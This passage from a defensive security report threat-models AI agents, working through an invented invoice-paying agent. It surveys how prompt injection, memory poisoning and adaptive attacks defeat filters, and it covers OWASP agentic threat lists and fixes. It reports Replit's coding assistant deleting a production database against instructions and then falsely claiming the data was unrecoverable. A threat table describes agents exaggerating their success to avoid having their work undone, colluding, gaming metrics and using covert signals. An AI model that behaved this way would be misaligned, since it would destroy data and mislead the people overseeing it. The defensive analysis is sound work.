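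The exact success rates may be unreliable. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, although it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300 cases. For simple attacks, the paper reports success rates of 56 per cent for function calling and 60 per cent for MCP in one place, but 45.3 and 38.7 per cent in another. The result for attacks with several stages is also hard to interpret. Gasmi and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if every stage succeeds, so adding stages to the same attack cannot make it more likely to work. Yet in one configuration, success rises from 35 per cent with one stage to 95 per cent with five. The longer chains must have contained different attacks, or the judge must have counted success differently.

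The models are also old. They include o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, all from 2024 or early 2025. Current models may resist many of these attacks, so the comparison between architectures is more likely to remain useful than the percentages.

### Do filters hold against attackers who adapt?

Rules on what an agent may combine make it less useful, and companies would have little reason to accept that if a filter could stop nearly every prompt injection. Many filters do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees which attempts fail and changes them.

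*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the best-known test of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which researchers attacked twelve published defences. Published results for most of these defences showed almost no successful attacks, but the researchers raised the success rate above 90 per cent for most of the twelve.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. It tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A defence that checked the model's replies with ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets placed in the system, and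 code can search replies for a known secret, but it can catch a false account number only if it has a reliable record to compare it with.

Training or instructing a model to ignore injections can also make it worse at its normal work. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 48 configurations on tasks such as translation, where the model has to preserve suspicious text without obeying it. None was both secure and faithful to the text. The most secure defences resisted 99.3 per cent of injections but handled only 71.0 to 73.9 per cent of the text correctly, while the most faithful model scored 96.5 per cent for fidelity and 47.8 per cent for security. An invoice agent with one of the most secure defences might drop a genuine line that reads like a command, such as "pay within ten days".

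Architectural defences have faced fewer adaptive attacks than filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* calls confidence in them premature because their developers mostly tested them against fixed benchmarks, as the developers of filters once did. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports on ten defences under an inexpensive adaptive attack and finds that some still give protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. This favours structural rules over filters, although an attacker with a larger budget might do better. A filter is still worth having as an extra layer, provided the design remains safe when the filter fails.

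### Agents that need all three properties

Many useful agents, including the invoice agent and almost any assistant that answers email, have to read strangers' messages, use private data and act on the result. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. If every agent in a company fails the test, the company can't use it to decide which to fix first.

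Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so developers should build agents for narrower tasks instead of trying to secure general-purpose ones. The company could let one component read invoices and return a few fields, and another make payments using account details that no email can change. The system as a whole would still read untrusted text and pay suppliers, but the text would no longer control where the money goes. A well-separated system can fail the Rule of Two just as a careless one can, so when a design fails, the reviewer should examine the individual data flows for such a separation or look for an approval that works.

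### Failures that need no injection

The rules also cover few of the problems that don't begin with hostile text. According to Help Net Security, OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten categories in its agentic Top 10, so a review based only on injection could miss the other four.

Supply chain attacks are one example. In March 2026, attackers published backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. These versions were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. Malicious code in a library can do harm without manipulating the model, so limiting what the agent reads gives no protection. The isolation patterns have the same gap, because FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the tools are trustworthy.

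Errors can also spread without an attacker, as the invented receipt rule does in MAESTRO's expenses scenario. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover hallucinations or misunderstood tasks, so passing a security check doesn't justify removing an approval meant to catch mistakes.

Help Net Security also describes a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP uses the case to argue that safety and security teams should work together, since an attacker could have exploited the same permissions through an injection. Tighter permissions would have helped against both the assistant's error and such an attack.

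The Rule of Two would not necessarily have required them. One of Meta's approved examples is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted data, can change production systems and runs with as little human intervention as possible. It has properties B and C but not A, so it passes, but it could still delete a database by mistake. Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. A reviewer would still have to ask whether the agent needs permission to delete anything.

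## Do the methods find the same threats?

Reviewers who use different methods look at different parts of a design. With a threat list they look for known problems, with an attack tree they look at the worst losses, and with the Rule of Two they look for a few combinations of abilities. Researchers can check whether the methods still find the same threats by applying them to one system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods for AI systems to the business intelligence system whose data flow diagram they drew.

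### Three methods on one email-processing system

In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and retrieved 337 papers. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and the full texts to 8. A paper had to describe a method that works from a system's architecture, consider threats relevant to generative AI, and have appeared in English at an established software engineering or security venue. They then chose three methods designed for generative AI:

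- **The AIaaS framework** (AI as a service) sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. Its software then helps to find threats, drawing on catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

The study did not test MAESTRO or MATRA. MAESTRO first appeared in a Cloud Security Alliance post, which probably would not have met the study's requirement for an established venue, and MATRA came out after the search.

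The system reads emails, writes market reports, registers customers and displays dashboards. The researchers analysed only the four of its 10 processes that use a language model, and the flows in and out of them. They applied each method themselves and matched the resulting threats to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. The table shows where in the system they found threats with each method.

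| Entry | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| LLM03 Supply chain | None | None | None |
| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
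| LLM05 Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| LLM07 System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| LLM09 Misinformation | None | None | None |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four of the nine applicable categories, and AIaaS found threats in three. Only AIaaS missed prompt injection, which is a serious omission for a system that reads strangers' emails.

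This is partly a matter of labelling, though. AIaaS includes evasion attacks, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. A forged email that makes a model ignore its instructions would fit that description, but the researchers assigned an OWASP category only when the match was clear, and they did not count evasion as prompt injection. They did count data poisoning as covered, although AIaaS doesn't list it either, because they could treat it as tampering under STRIDE. A reviewer using AIaaS might therefore notice that outsiders can influence the model, but would get no explicit reminder to look for instructions hidden in text.

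### The categories that all three methods missed

None of the methods found a threat in the other five applicable categories. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say the methods missed supply chain threats because none has diagram symbols or catalogue entries for components such as third-party AI libraries and container images. Reviewers who go through a diagram element by element will not ask about a component that isn't on it. The invoice agent's diagram has the same gap, since it shows an agent that reads PDFs but not the library that opens them.

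Missing excessive agency would matter even more for the invoice agent. ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would probably lead a reviewer to the first half of F1, the email text that reaches the model. Judging by this case, neither would lead the reviewer to the second half, whether the model should be able to pay anyone. The reviewer could miss F2, the service account that opens every supplier's records, for the same reason.

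The researchers had no independent list of the system's real flaws, so a "None" could mean that a method overlooked a threat or that the threat was minor in this system. An attacker could do less with software that writes market reports than with software that pays invoices. The threats in the filled cells may not be real, because nobody attacked the system to check. The comparison also used the language-model threat list, not the agentic one, so it does not measure how well the methods cover risks from messages between agents or misplaced trust in an agent's advice.

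ReversingLabs, a software security company, points out that excessive agency has since risen to third in OWASP's list, so missing it looks worse than it would have under the 2025 edition.

### How the developers rated the methods

Seven members of the company's development team rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities. These included whether it found important threats, whether it suggested clear fixes and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average for every quality. AIaaS scored above ADMIn for finding relevant threats, revealing ones the team would have missed, suggesting fixes and fitting into existing work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because one of its three parts deals with attacks on models, and this company uses an outside provider's models.

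These ratings do not match the coverage results. The developers rated AIaaS above ADMIn for finding relevant threats, even though only ADMIn led to prompt injection, which they named as one of the most valuable threats in the exercise. AIaaS describes threats and the assets they affect in more detail, and this may have mattered more to the developers than the missing category. A team that chooses a method by how useful its report seems could therefore choose one with a worse gap in coverage.

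All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to trace where a model's mistakes can spread, who has to check them and when too much trust in the model becomes dangerous. Tracing these would lead a reviewer directly to F4, the approval screen that shows only the agent's summary.

The developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied them, so their effort scores are expectations. The ratings also come from only seven people at one company. Still, one developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, the team wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to its ticket system.

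### Gaps in OWASP's guide for several agents

All three methods in the case study come from academic papers, but practitioners' guides have gaps too. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared 17 classes of threat with version 1.0 of OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems and judged that it did not cover ten of them and partly covered the other seven.

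| Proposed threat | What can happen | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | A planning agent gives vague subgoals, and another agent takes invalid actions | None |
| Metric overfitting | Agents produce what a test rewards without doing the task | None |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | An agent that should only check work inherits the power to act | None |
| Evaluation framework failures | Vague success criteria let false answers pass | None |
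| Delegation pressure exploits | A planning agent overrides a checking agent's objections | None |
| Affective prompt framing | Confident or emotional wording sways another agent | None |
| Emergent covert coordination | Agents develop signals that a filter doesn't recognise | None |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | An attacker splits a harmful task among agents that each look harmless | None |
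| Context distortion from security monitoring | A filter removes words that another agent needs | None |
| Multi-agent context confusion | An agent mixes up messages from agents with different roles | None |
| Goal drift in delegated chains | The task changes a little each time an agent passes it on | Partial |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent's false output spreads because others trust it | Partial |
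| Emergent collusion | Agents approve each other's work to improve their scores | Partial |
| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | An agent exaggerates its success to avoid having its work undone | Partial |
| Multi-agent backdoors | Hidden functions in a model let copies of it coordinate | Partial |
| Emergent insider threats | Agents with conflicting goals attack each other | Partial |
| AI supply chain social engineering | AI-written messages manipulate the people who maintain open-source software | Partial |

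Most of these threats were predictions when the paper appeared in August 2025. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call their approach anticipatory, meaning they consider what is possible without waiting for incidents. They illustrate each class with a short scenario and report no tests of their own.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt cite other work that gives some support to a few of the classes. Researchers using the NetSafe framework planted harmful or false content in some agents and measured how it spread through different networks. One effect they studied, agents accepting and amplifying another agent's false statement, is close to hallucinated inference. Another project used a hidden-role game to study how models handle deception. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also list secret codes among the behaviours that appeared in the few existing evaluations, but they do not name the experiment.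 The supply chain class has a real precedent in the xz Utils case, where an attacker manipulated the maintainer of an open-source tool over a long period. The version in which AI writes the messages on a mass scale was a prediction.

Some of the gaps are also narrower than the table suggests. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt write that OWASP treats hallucinations as isolated events, but T5 in *Agentic AI* already covers false information that spreads to other agents. The agentic Top 10, which came out four months after their paper, partly fills other gaps. Sotiropoulos includes inherited roles in his description of ASI03 and collusion in his description of ASI10, although that collusion is between compromised or malicious agents.

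A design review can find only some of the 17. If the invoice agent's company added a second agent to check contracts, a reviewer could see from the design whether that agent inherits the right to pay and whether the first agent can overrule it. The reviewer could not see whether the agents would later develop a secret code. For such behaviour, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose testing a running system, for example by delaying or corrupting messages, or by letting the agents interact for a long time and logging everything.

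### Which threats have confirmed cases?

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, covers security failures that have already happened. According to Help Net Security, it links vulnerability records, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk, whereas the previous year's edition described plausible threats.

The table below combines cases from Help Net Security's account with cases Sotiropoulos gives for particular entries. Sotiropoulos assigned the labels for EchoLeak, Auto-GPT, Gemini and Replit. The other labels come from comparing the cases with OWASP's definitions.

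| Entry | Case | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak: a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data | Working exploit |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Backdoored versions of LiteLLM; a malicious MCP server for Postmark | Attacks through published software |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Flaws in the coding tools Cursor and Codex CLI | Published vulnerabilities |
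| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | A web page could make Auto-GPT run an attacker's commands and break out of its container | Demonstration |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini could distort its answers weeks later | Demonstration |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database | Failure in use, without an attacker |

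OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 also named a case for ASI02, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. The LiteLLM attack may now provide a case for ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse), because the bot behind it stole a token that let it publish new versions of the package.

A published vulnerability proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has suffered one. In the Cursor flaw, the agent ran certain approved commands without asking the user. An attacker who had altered the agent's working environment could make one of those commands, such as "git branch", run harmful code. The list of approved commands would look like a control on a diagram, but in this attack it removed the user's only chance to object.

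Help Net Security calls coding agents the "epicenter" of the new attack data. Much of this emphasis rests on the fact that 28 of the 53 projects OWASP tracks are coding agents, but that count doesn't measure how many incidents involved one. The five projects with the most security advisories have 118 in total. The workflow platform n8n has 57 of them, more than the combined 33 for the two coding agents in the group, Claude Code and Roo-Code.

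According to Help Net Security's headline, prompt injection drives most security failures in production. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories, but this can't support the headline because the other four categories could account for most incidents. Several of the article's own cases, including LiteLLM, the Postmark server and Replit, happened without prompt injection.

The figure gives reviewers a good reason to look for prompt injection early, since one injection flaw can lead to a changed goal, a misused tool or a poisoned memory. They still have to assess those categories after finding it. For example, a reviewer who writes "prompt injection possible" for the invoice agent has to establish whether it could cause a false payment, a leaked contract or a forged note in memory.

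### Why published incidents cannot show how common a threat is

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out the cause and publishes it. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but forged bank details in an agent's memory may look like an ordinary payment error weeks later. A company that loses money this way may also prefer to keep the loss private.

The choice of where to look adds another bias. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the survey of 53 projects uses GitHub data from April 2026, and the number of advisories seems to depend on a project's popularity and how active its community is, as well as on its autonomy. Unlike a popular open-source project, an invoice agent that a company built for itself doesn't have many people searching for flaws or a public place to report them. OWASP's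 quarterly incident round-ups aren't representative samples either, since OWASP describes the one for April to June 2026 as six selected cases.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate, because that also requires the number of agents in use. Coding is the main business use of AI by almost a factor of ten, according to an analysis by the investment firm a16z cited by Help Net Security. Coding agents would therefore produce more incidents than other agents even if each one were equally safe.

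An invented example shows how far these effects can distort the public record. Suppose 10,000 coding agents have 100 incidents in a year, and half of these become public. Meanwhile, 500 invoice agents have 20 incidents, and one in ten becomes public. The public record then contains 50 incidents with coding agents and 2 with invoice agents, a ratio of 25 to 1. But there were 4 incidents per 100 invoice agents, compared with 1 per 100 coding agents.

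Published cases can still prove that a threat is real and belongs in a review, but a lack of them doesn't justify removing it. The lack of a named case for ASI09, for example, would be a poor reason to ignore F4, because someone who approves a fraudulent payment on an agent's advice may never learn that the agent was involved.

### What is known about combining methods

All three methods in the case study missed two threats that appear in the incident record, supply chain attacks and excessive agency. Supply chain attacks are among the best-documented threats to agents, and the Replit failure depended on excessive agency, meaning that the agent had more power than its task required. The paper that identified gaps in the multi-agent guide cited no comparable incidents for most of them. A team with limited time should therefore deal with installed components and excessive permissions before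 secret codes between agents.

Combining the three methods would not have closed those gaps. Together they cover four of the nine applicable categories, the same number as ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI alone. Combining them does locate some threats more completely. For data and model poisoning, ADMIn identified processes and incoming flows, and ThreatFinderAI identified incoming and outgoing flows, so a team that used both would check all three places. For information disclosure, ThreatFinderAI alone identified every place that the other two did.

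The extra coverage also takes more work, because ThreatFinderAI uses its own diagram notation. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to redraw the system and then translate the threats back to the original processes and flows, and some threats had no exact counterpart.

A second method is more likely to help if it starts from different information. The three methods in the study all apply a catalogue of AI attacks to a diagram, which may be why they share so many gaps. OWASP's T17 covers models, libraries and other components, and the Rule of Two involves checking what an agent can change. Either check would, in principle, expose something the three methods missed. An attack tree could then show that F3 and F4 together allow a fraudulent payment, which neither check would reveal.

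The case study cannot show whether that works in practice. In a fair test, organisers would plant flaws in an agent system, confirm them, and give the system to separate teams, each using one method or a combination. They would count the flaws each team found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. Without the hours, a combination could look better only because its team had worked longer.

Until a company has such evidence for its own kind of system, it can make up for the known gaps without adopting a second full method. For the invoice agent, the reviewers could add two lists to the data flow diagram: every component the developers installed, with its source and version, and every action the service account permits, including those the agent doesn't need. The first list would bring the PDF library into the review, and the second would reveal F2.

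## How a finding is labelled and turned into a fix

After the reviewers record the invoice agent's four flaws, someone still has to decide what to change, check that the change works and take responsibility for the remaining risk. A label can help with some of these decisions, but it can lead a team to the wrong fix for F4, the approval screen that shows only the agent's summary.

### From a flaw to a closed finding

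No single standard covers the whole process, so the steps below combine advice from OWASP, NIST and the attack-tree method MATRA, with F1 as the example.

1. **Describe the flow, the missing control and the harm.** Text from a supplier's email reaches the model, which chooses the account number and the amount for the payment tool. Nothing outside the model checks these values, so the company may pay a fraudster.
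2. **Label the cause, then the consequences.** The primary label is agent goal hijack, because a stranger's text can steer the agent. Tool misuse is a secondary label, because the harm comes through the payment tool.
3. **Record the list and edition.** A label such as "ASI01:2026, agent goal hijack" will still make sense if OWASP renumbers its entries.
4. **Choose a control that breaks the attack path.** The reviewers follow the path from the email to the payment and look for a point where ordinary software can stop the attack, whatever the model does.
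5. **Name an owner and a test.** The owner should be one person. The test should state which result would show that the fix has failed.
6. **Record the residual risk.** The record includes the name of the person who accepts it.
7. **Decide on the release.** The company can release the agent, hold it back or release it with fewer functions. It could, for instance, launch the invoice agent without the payment tool and have staff enter the payments that the agent prepares.

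A finding's description matters more than its label. A developer who reads that nothing checks the account number can start work even if the label is wrong, but one who reads only "ASI01, high priority" doesn't know which part of the system to change.

The team can close the finding when the fix passes its test, or when someone authorized to accept the flaw does so. A developer's note that the code has changed is not enough.

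### Choosing the primary label

Many flaws fit several threat-list entries. In its guide to AIVSS, a scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, OWASP says that tool misuse, goal manipulation and access control violations often overlap or reinforce each other. A team therefore needs a written rule for choosing labels. One workable rule is to base the primary label on the missing control described in the finding, and to add a secondary label only for a consequence that the described attack path reaches. If no entry fits, the team should write "none".

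The likely primary labels for F1 to F4 are ASI01, ASI03, ASI06 and ASI09, in that order. The first three fit well. ASI01 covers the email text that can trigger a payment (F1), ASI03 covers the service account that opens every supplier's records (F2), and ASI06 covers the unchecked long-term memory (F3). ASI06 fits even if the false note comes from an old email that nobody corrected, because *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) includes stale data as well as malicious data under that entry.

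ASI09 fits F4 less well because it concerns people who trust an agent too much. The finance employee might not trust the agent at all, but the screen shows nothing else to base a decision on. Someone who reads only the label may conclude the employee needs training, so the finding should state which data is missing from the screen.

### The four findings with their fixes

The fixes in this table are proposals for the invented invoice agent. All ASI labels refer to the 2026 edition.

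| Finding and label | Reason for the label | Fix | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F1:** ASI01, secondary ASI02 | Email text can steer the decision to pay | The payment tool accepts only a supplier ID and an amount. It takes the account from a register that only finance staff can edit, and enforces a limit for each supplier | Call the tool directly with a false account number, then with an excessive amount. It must refuse both | The agent may pay a real supplier money that the company does not owe |
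| **F2:** ASI03, secondary LLM02:2025 (sensitive information disclosure) | One account has more access than any task needs | Ordinary code issues a credential for one supplier's records, which expires when the task ends | Use supplier A's credential to request B's contract, then use it again after the task. Both attempts must fail | Someone who takes over a supplier's mailbox may obtain that supplier's own terms |
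| **F3:** ASI06 | Unchecked text persists and affects later tasks | Memory accepts only listed fields, such as a contact's name and language, with a link to the source email | Try to save an account number in every permitted field. The software must reject it each time | A false contact name may survive until someone corrects it |
| **F4:** ASI09 | The approver has to rely on the agent's summary | The screen shows the original invoice next to the account and amount in the payment request. Approval covers exactly those values | Mix altered payments into a trial and count how many the staff reject | A tired approver may still miss a difference |

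The tests for F1, F2 and F3 don't involve the model. If the payment tool rejects a false account number when a tester calls it directly, it will also reject one from a model misled by an email. Sending the agent a hundred malicious emails would measure how often this model follows their instructions. That rate is worth knowing, but it may change with the next version of the model.

The F4 test depends on people, so the number of altered payments they are tested on matters. A trial with five altered payments among fifty is easy to run and could quickly expose a bad screen, but it cannot prove that a screen is good. Staff who miss 45 per cent of altered payments would still catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate of 10 per cent with similar confidence, staff would have to catch 29 out of 29.

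The fixes also need different owners. The payment tool's developers can fix F1, but F2 probably belongs to whoever administers the company's accounts. F4 needs someone from finance, since developers may not know what an approver checks.

### One label with different fixes, and one fix for several labels

In OWASP's AIVSS guide, a disgruntled employee with extensive access rights plants false data in the document store that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent then leaks internal information. ASI06 fits this scenario and F3 equally well. But the fix for F3 restricts what the agent saves from emails, so it wouldn't stop an employee who changes the documents directly. The company would have to limit who can change the documents, require a second person to approve changes and keep earlier versions. Those measures wouldn't fix F3, because there the agent itself is authorised to write.

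The same thing happens with ASI03. In another scenario from the guide, an agent reuses administrator credentials from an earlier session. Making credentials expire at the end of each session would fix that. It would not fix F2 if each new set of the invoice agent's credentials still opened every supplier's records.

One change can also address several findings with different labels. If the payment tool takes account numbers only from the finance register, a forged number can no longer reach a payment through an email (F1, ASI01), a stored note (F3, ASI06) or a misleading summary (F4, ASI09). This removes the most expensive attack from all three findings. A team that worked label by label might instead buy an injection filter and a memory scanner, and train the approvers.

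This change fixes only the account-number part of the three findings. The agent could still save other false facts, and the approver could still miss an inflated amount, so the team should close that part of each finding and keep the rest open.

### What OWASP's playbooks provide

OWASP's guide *Agentic AI* contains playbooks with countermeasures. The text refers to five playbooks, but OWASP's summary table lists six. The sixth covers systems with several agents, so it doesn't apply to the invoice agent. Each playbook has proactive steps to prevent an attack, reactive steps to respond to one and detective steps to monitor the system. OWASP organises the playbooks by T entries, so a team that has recorded only ASI labels needs to look up the matching T numbers.

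| Finding | Playbooks | Measures that fit | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (T6, T2) | 1: manipulated reasoning; 3: tools and supply chains | Restrict access to tools, require approval for financial actions, log tool calls | Which payment details the model may choose |
| F2 (T3) | 3; 4: identity and privileges | Grant only the permissions a role needs, and only while it needs them | How the software knows which supplier a task concerns |
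| F3 (T1, T5) | 2: memory | Save content only from trusted sources, record where it came from, keep versions to restore | Which facts the agent may save |
| F4 (T15, T10) | 5: human oversight | Limit the number of requests, show the riskiest ones first | What the approver sees |

The memory playbook comes closest to a finished fix. For the other findings, the measures describe a type of control but leave the most important design decision open.

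Playbook 5 could even make F4 worse. OWASP recommends AI-assisted summaries that explain decisions clearly and concisely so that reviewers can decide faster. The invoice agent already has such a summary, and F4 exists because the screen shows nothing else. A developer who looked up the label and followed this advice might improve the summary's wording and close the ticket. The recommendation makes sense as a remedy for overload if the summary appears alongside the source data.

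Two playbooks also give conflicting advice on payments. Playbook 3 includes explicit user approval for any tool use that involves financial functions, while Playbook 5 recommends automating low-risk approvals. The company's 10,000-euro threshold fits Playbook 5 but not Playbook 3. OWASP cannot know how large a loss the company could bear, so the finance director has to settle the conflict and record why.

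Monitoring could also miss the forged bank account. One measure in Playbook 2 flags memory that the agent rewrites unusually often, but the attacker needs to add only one ordinary-looking entry. Recording the source of each entry would be more useful here, because an investigator could trace the forged one back to the email.

OWASP's step headings are only a rough guide. OWASP lists human verification before an agent runs code with elevated privileges as a reactive step, although this check can stop the code from running. A team looking for preventive measures should therefore read all three groups of steps.

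### Securing Agentic Applications

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) complements the threat guide with technical recommendations on design, development and deployment for people who build and defend agents. One example, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*, is that an agent should ask for the user's credentials when a task involves that person's browser or computer. No user is present when the invoice agent receives an email, so the company would need another way to limit the agent's authority, such as the credential for a single supplier in the table above.

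OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026, applies to systems with one agent or several. It covers how to design them securely and reduce threats, manage identities and access, protect agents while they run, secure the supply chain and test whether the protection works. These topics correspond more to engineering tasks than to threat entries. The person responsible for F2 would start with identity and access controls, whichever label the reviewer chose.

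### Does the primary label lead to the best control?

Trent's blog post goes more directly from label to fix, listing suggested controls, detection ideas and management checks under each ASI entry. He also connects them to the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies' May 2026 guidance on adopting AI agents.

The route works for F2 and F3. Under ASI03, Trent recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task. Under ASI06, he recommends recording the source of all content, assigning the content a trust level and validating it before the agent saves it. Both recommendations are close to the fixes in the table.

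F1's primary label, ASI01, leads to weaker controls. One of Trent's controls for ASI01 is an "intent gate", which checks before a high-impact action that the plan still matches the agent's original objective. The invoice agent's objective is to pay invoices, so a payment to a fraudster's account appears to match it. The more useful control is listed under ASI02, so someone who searched only under ASI01 would miss it. There, Trent recommends checking the values in every tool call and allowing only approved ones.

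Developers should therefore also look for controls under the secondary labels. For each candidate control, they should identify the step in the attack path where it would stop the forged account number. If they can't name such a step, the control may still be useful, but it doesn't fix this finding.

### The Agent Control Standard

A rule needs a place in the software where it can take effect. Agent frameworks differ in how they let outside software intervene, so it is hard to reuse a rule across twenty agents. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, an open specification, addresses this by defining how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can step in. It also defines how a company can use those hooks to enforce its policies while the agent runs.

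According to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use*, the agent triggers a hook when it receives input, calls an external tool, runs code or stores a memory. A guardian agent then checks the proposed action against a set of rules and returns a verdict.

The invoice agent could use these hooks to address three of its findings. A rule at the payment call could refuse any account missing from the finance register. A rule on searches of supplier records could compare the requested supplier with the one the current task concerns. A rule on saving notes could reject any field that isn't on the permitted list. F4 still needs a new approval screen.

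The name "guardian agent" doesn't specify how the guardian decides. If it uses a language model to check whether a payment looks legitimate, a malicious invoice may mislead that model too. Using ordinary code to compare the payment with the register avoids this problem.

A product can also support the standard without being able to block everything. The project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, says a company should be able to inspect what an agent consists of, trace what it did and why, and steer its actions. The first public version covers definitions, logging and an inventory of components. The roadmap schedules the ability to deny or modify actions through MCP and A2A, the interfaces for tools and for other agents, for version 3. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Pillar Security, a vendor that took part in the project, explains that only a small core is mandatory.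 Companies choose whether to add layers such as the inventory or a record of where data came from. A buyer should therefore try a forbidden payment and see whether the product stops it or only logs it.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is also shortened to ACS and likewise defines where and how software enforces policies on agents. To avoid confusion, reviewers who prescribe "an ACS rule" in a finding should give the specification's full name.

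### Crosswalks from labels to controls

A company that already has a catalogue of controls can use a crosswalk to find the ones related to a label. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in the financial industry, includes the agentic Top 10 in its AI Governance Framework. The FINOS index lists ASI01, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06, ASI07 and ASI09, with a link for each.

The primary labels of F1, F3 and F4 are on that list. F2's label, ASI03, is not, and neither is ASI02, which led to the better control for F1. A control may still exist for a label that isn't listed. Restricting an account's permissions, for example, is one of the oldest measures in computer security, but the team would have to look for it by subject.

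OWASP published another crosswalk with version 0.8 of AIVSS. It relates the scoring system to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, for use in risk assessments and compliance work. Such tables help auditors quickly see which requirement a fix supports. But auditors can't use them to distinguish F3 from the case where the employee alters the document store, because both have the same label.

### Scoring F1 with AIVSS

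A company that has more findings than it can fix at once also has to decide which to fix first. OWASP's AIVSS scoring system builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage would follow. Version 0.8 of AIVSS dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

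AIVSS adds points for features of the agent that can make a flaw more harmful. OWASP gives the example of a database injection flaw. In a passive reporting tool it is dangerous, but an agent with the same flaw might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor on its own. The calculation has two parts:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

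The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attackers can often reuse a prompt injection as plain text, without writing a program. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak or no countermeasures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong, validated ones.

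To exploit F1, an attacker only has to send an email. The attack requires no login or unusual conditions, and no employee has to act because payments of up to 10,000 euros go out without approval. If the reviewers rate the damage to integrity High and count the leak of contracts under F2, the CVSS 4.0 vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which gives a score of 8.7.

The reviewers then give each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1:

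| Factor | Invoice agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes smaller payments without approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has a few tools that can read and write | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary text can lead directly to a tool call | 1.0 |
| Context | Uses emails, contracts and notes on one supplier | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | May respond differently to the same email | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Keeps partial logs (an assumption) | 0.5 |
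| Persistence | Has long-term memory | 1.0 |
| Identity | Always uses the same service account | 0.0 |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own tools or instructions | 0.0 |
| **Sum** | | **5.5** |

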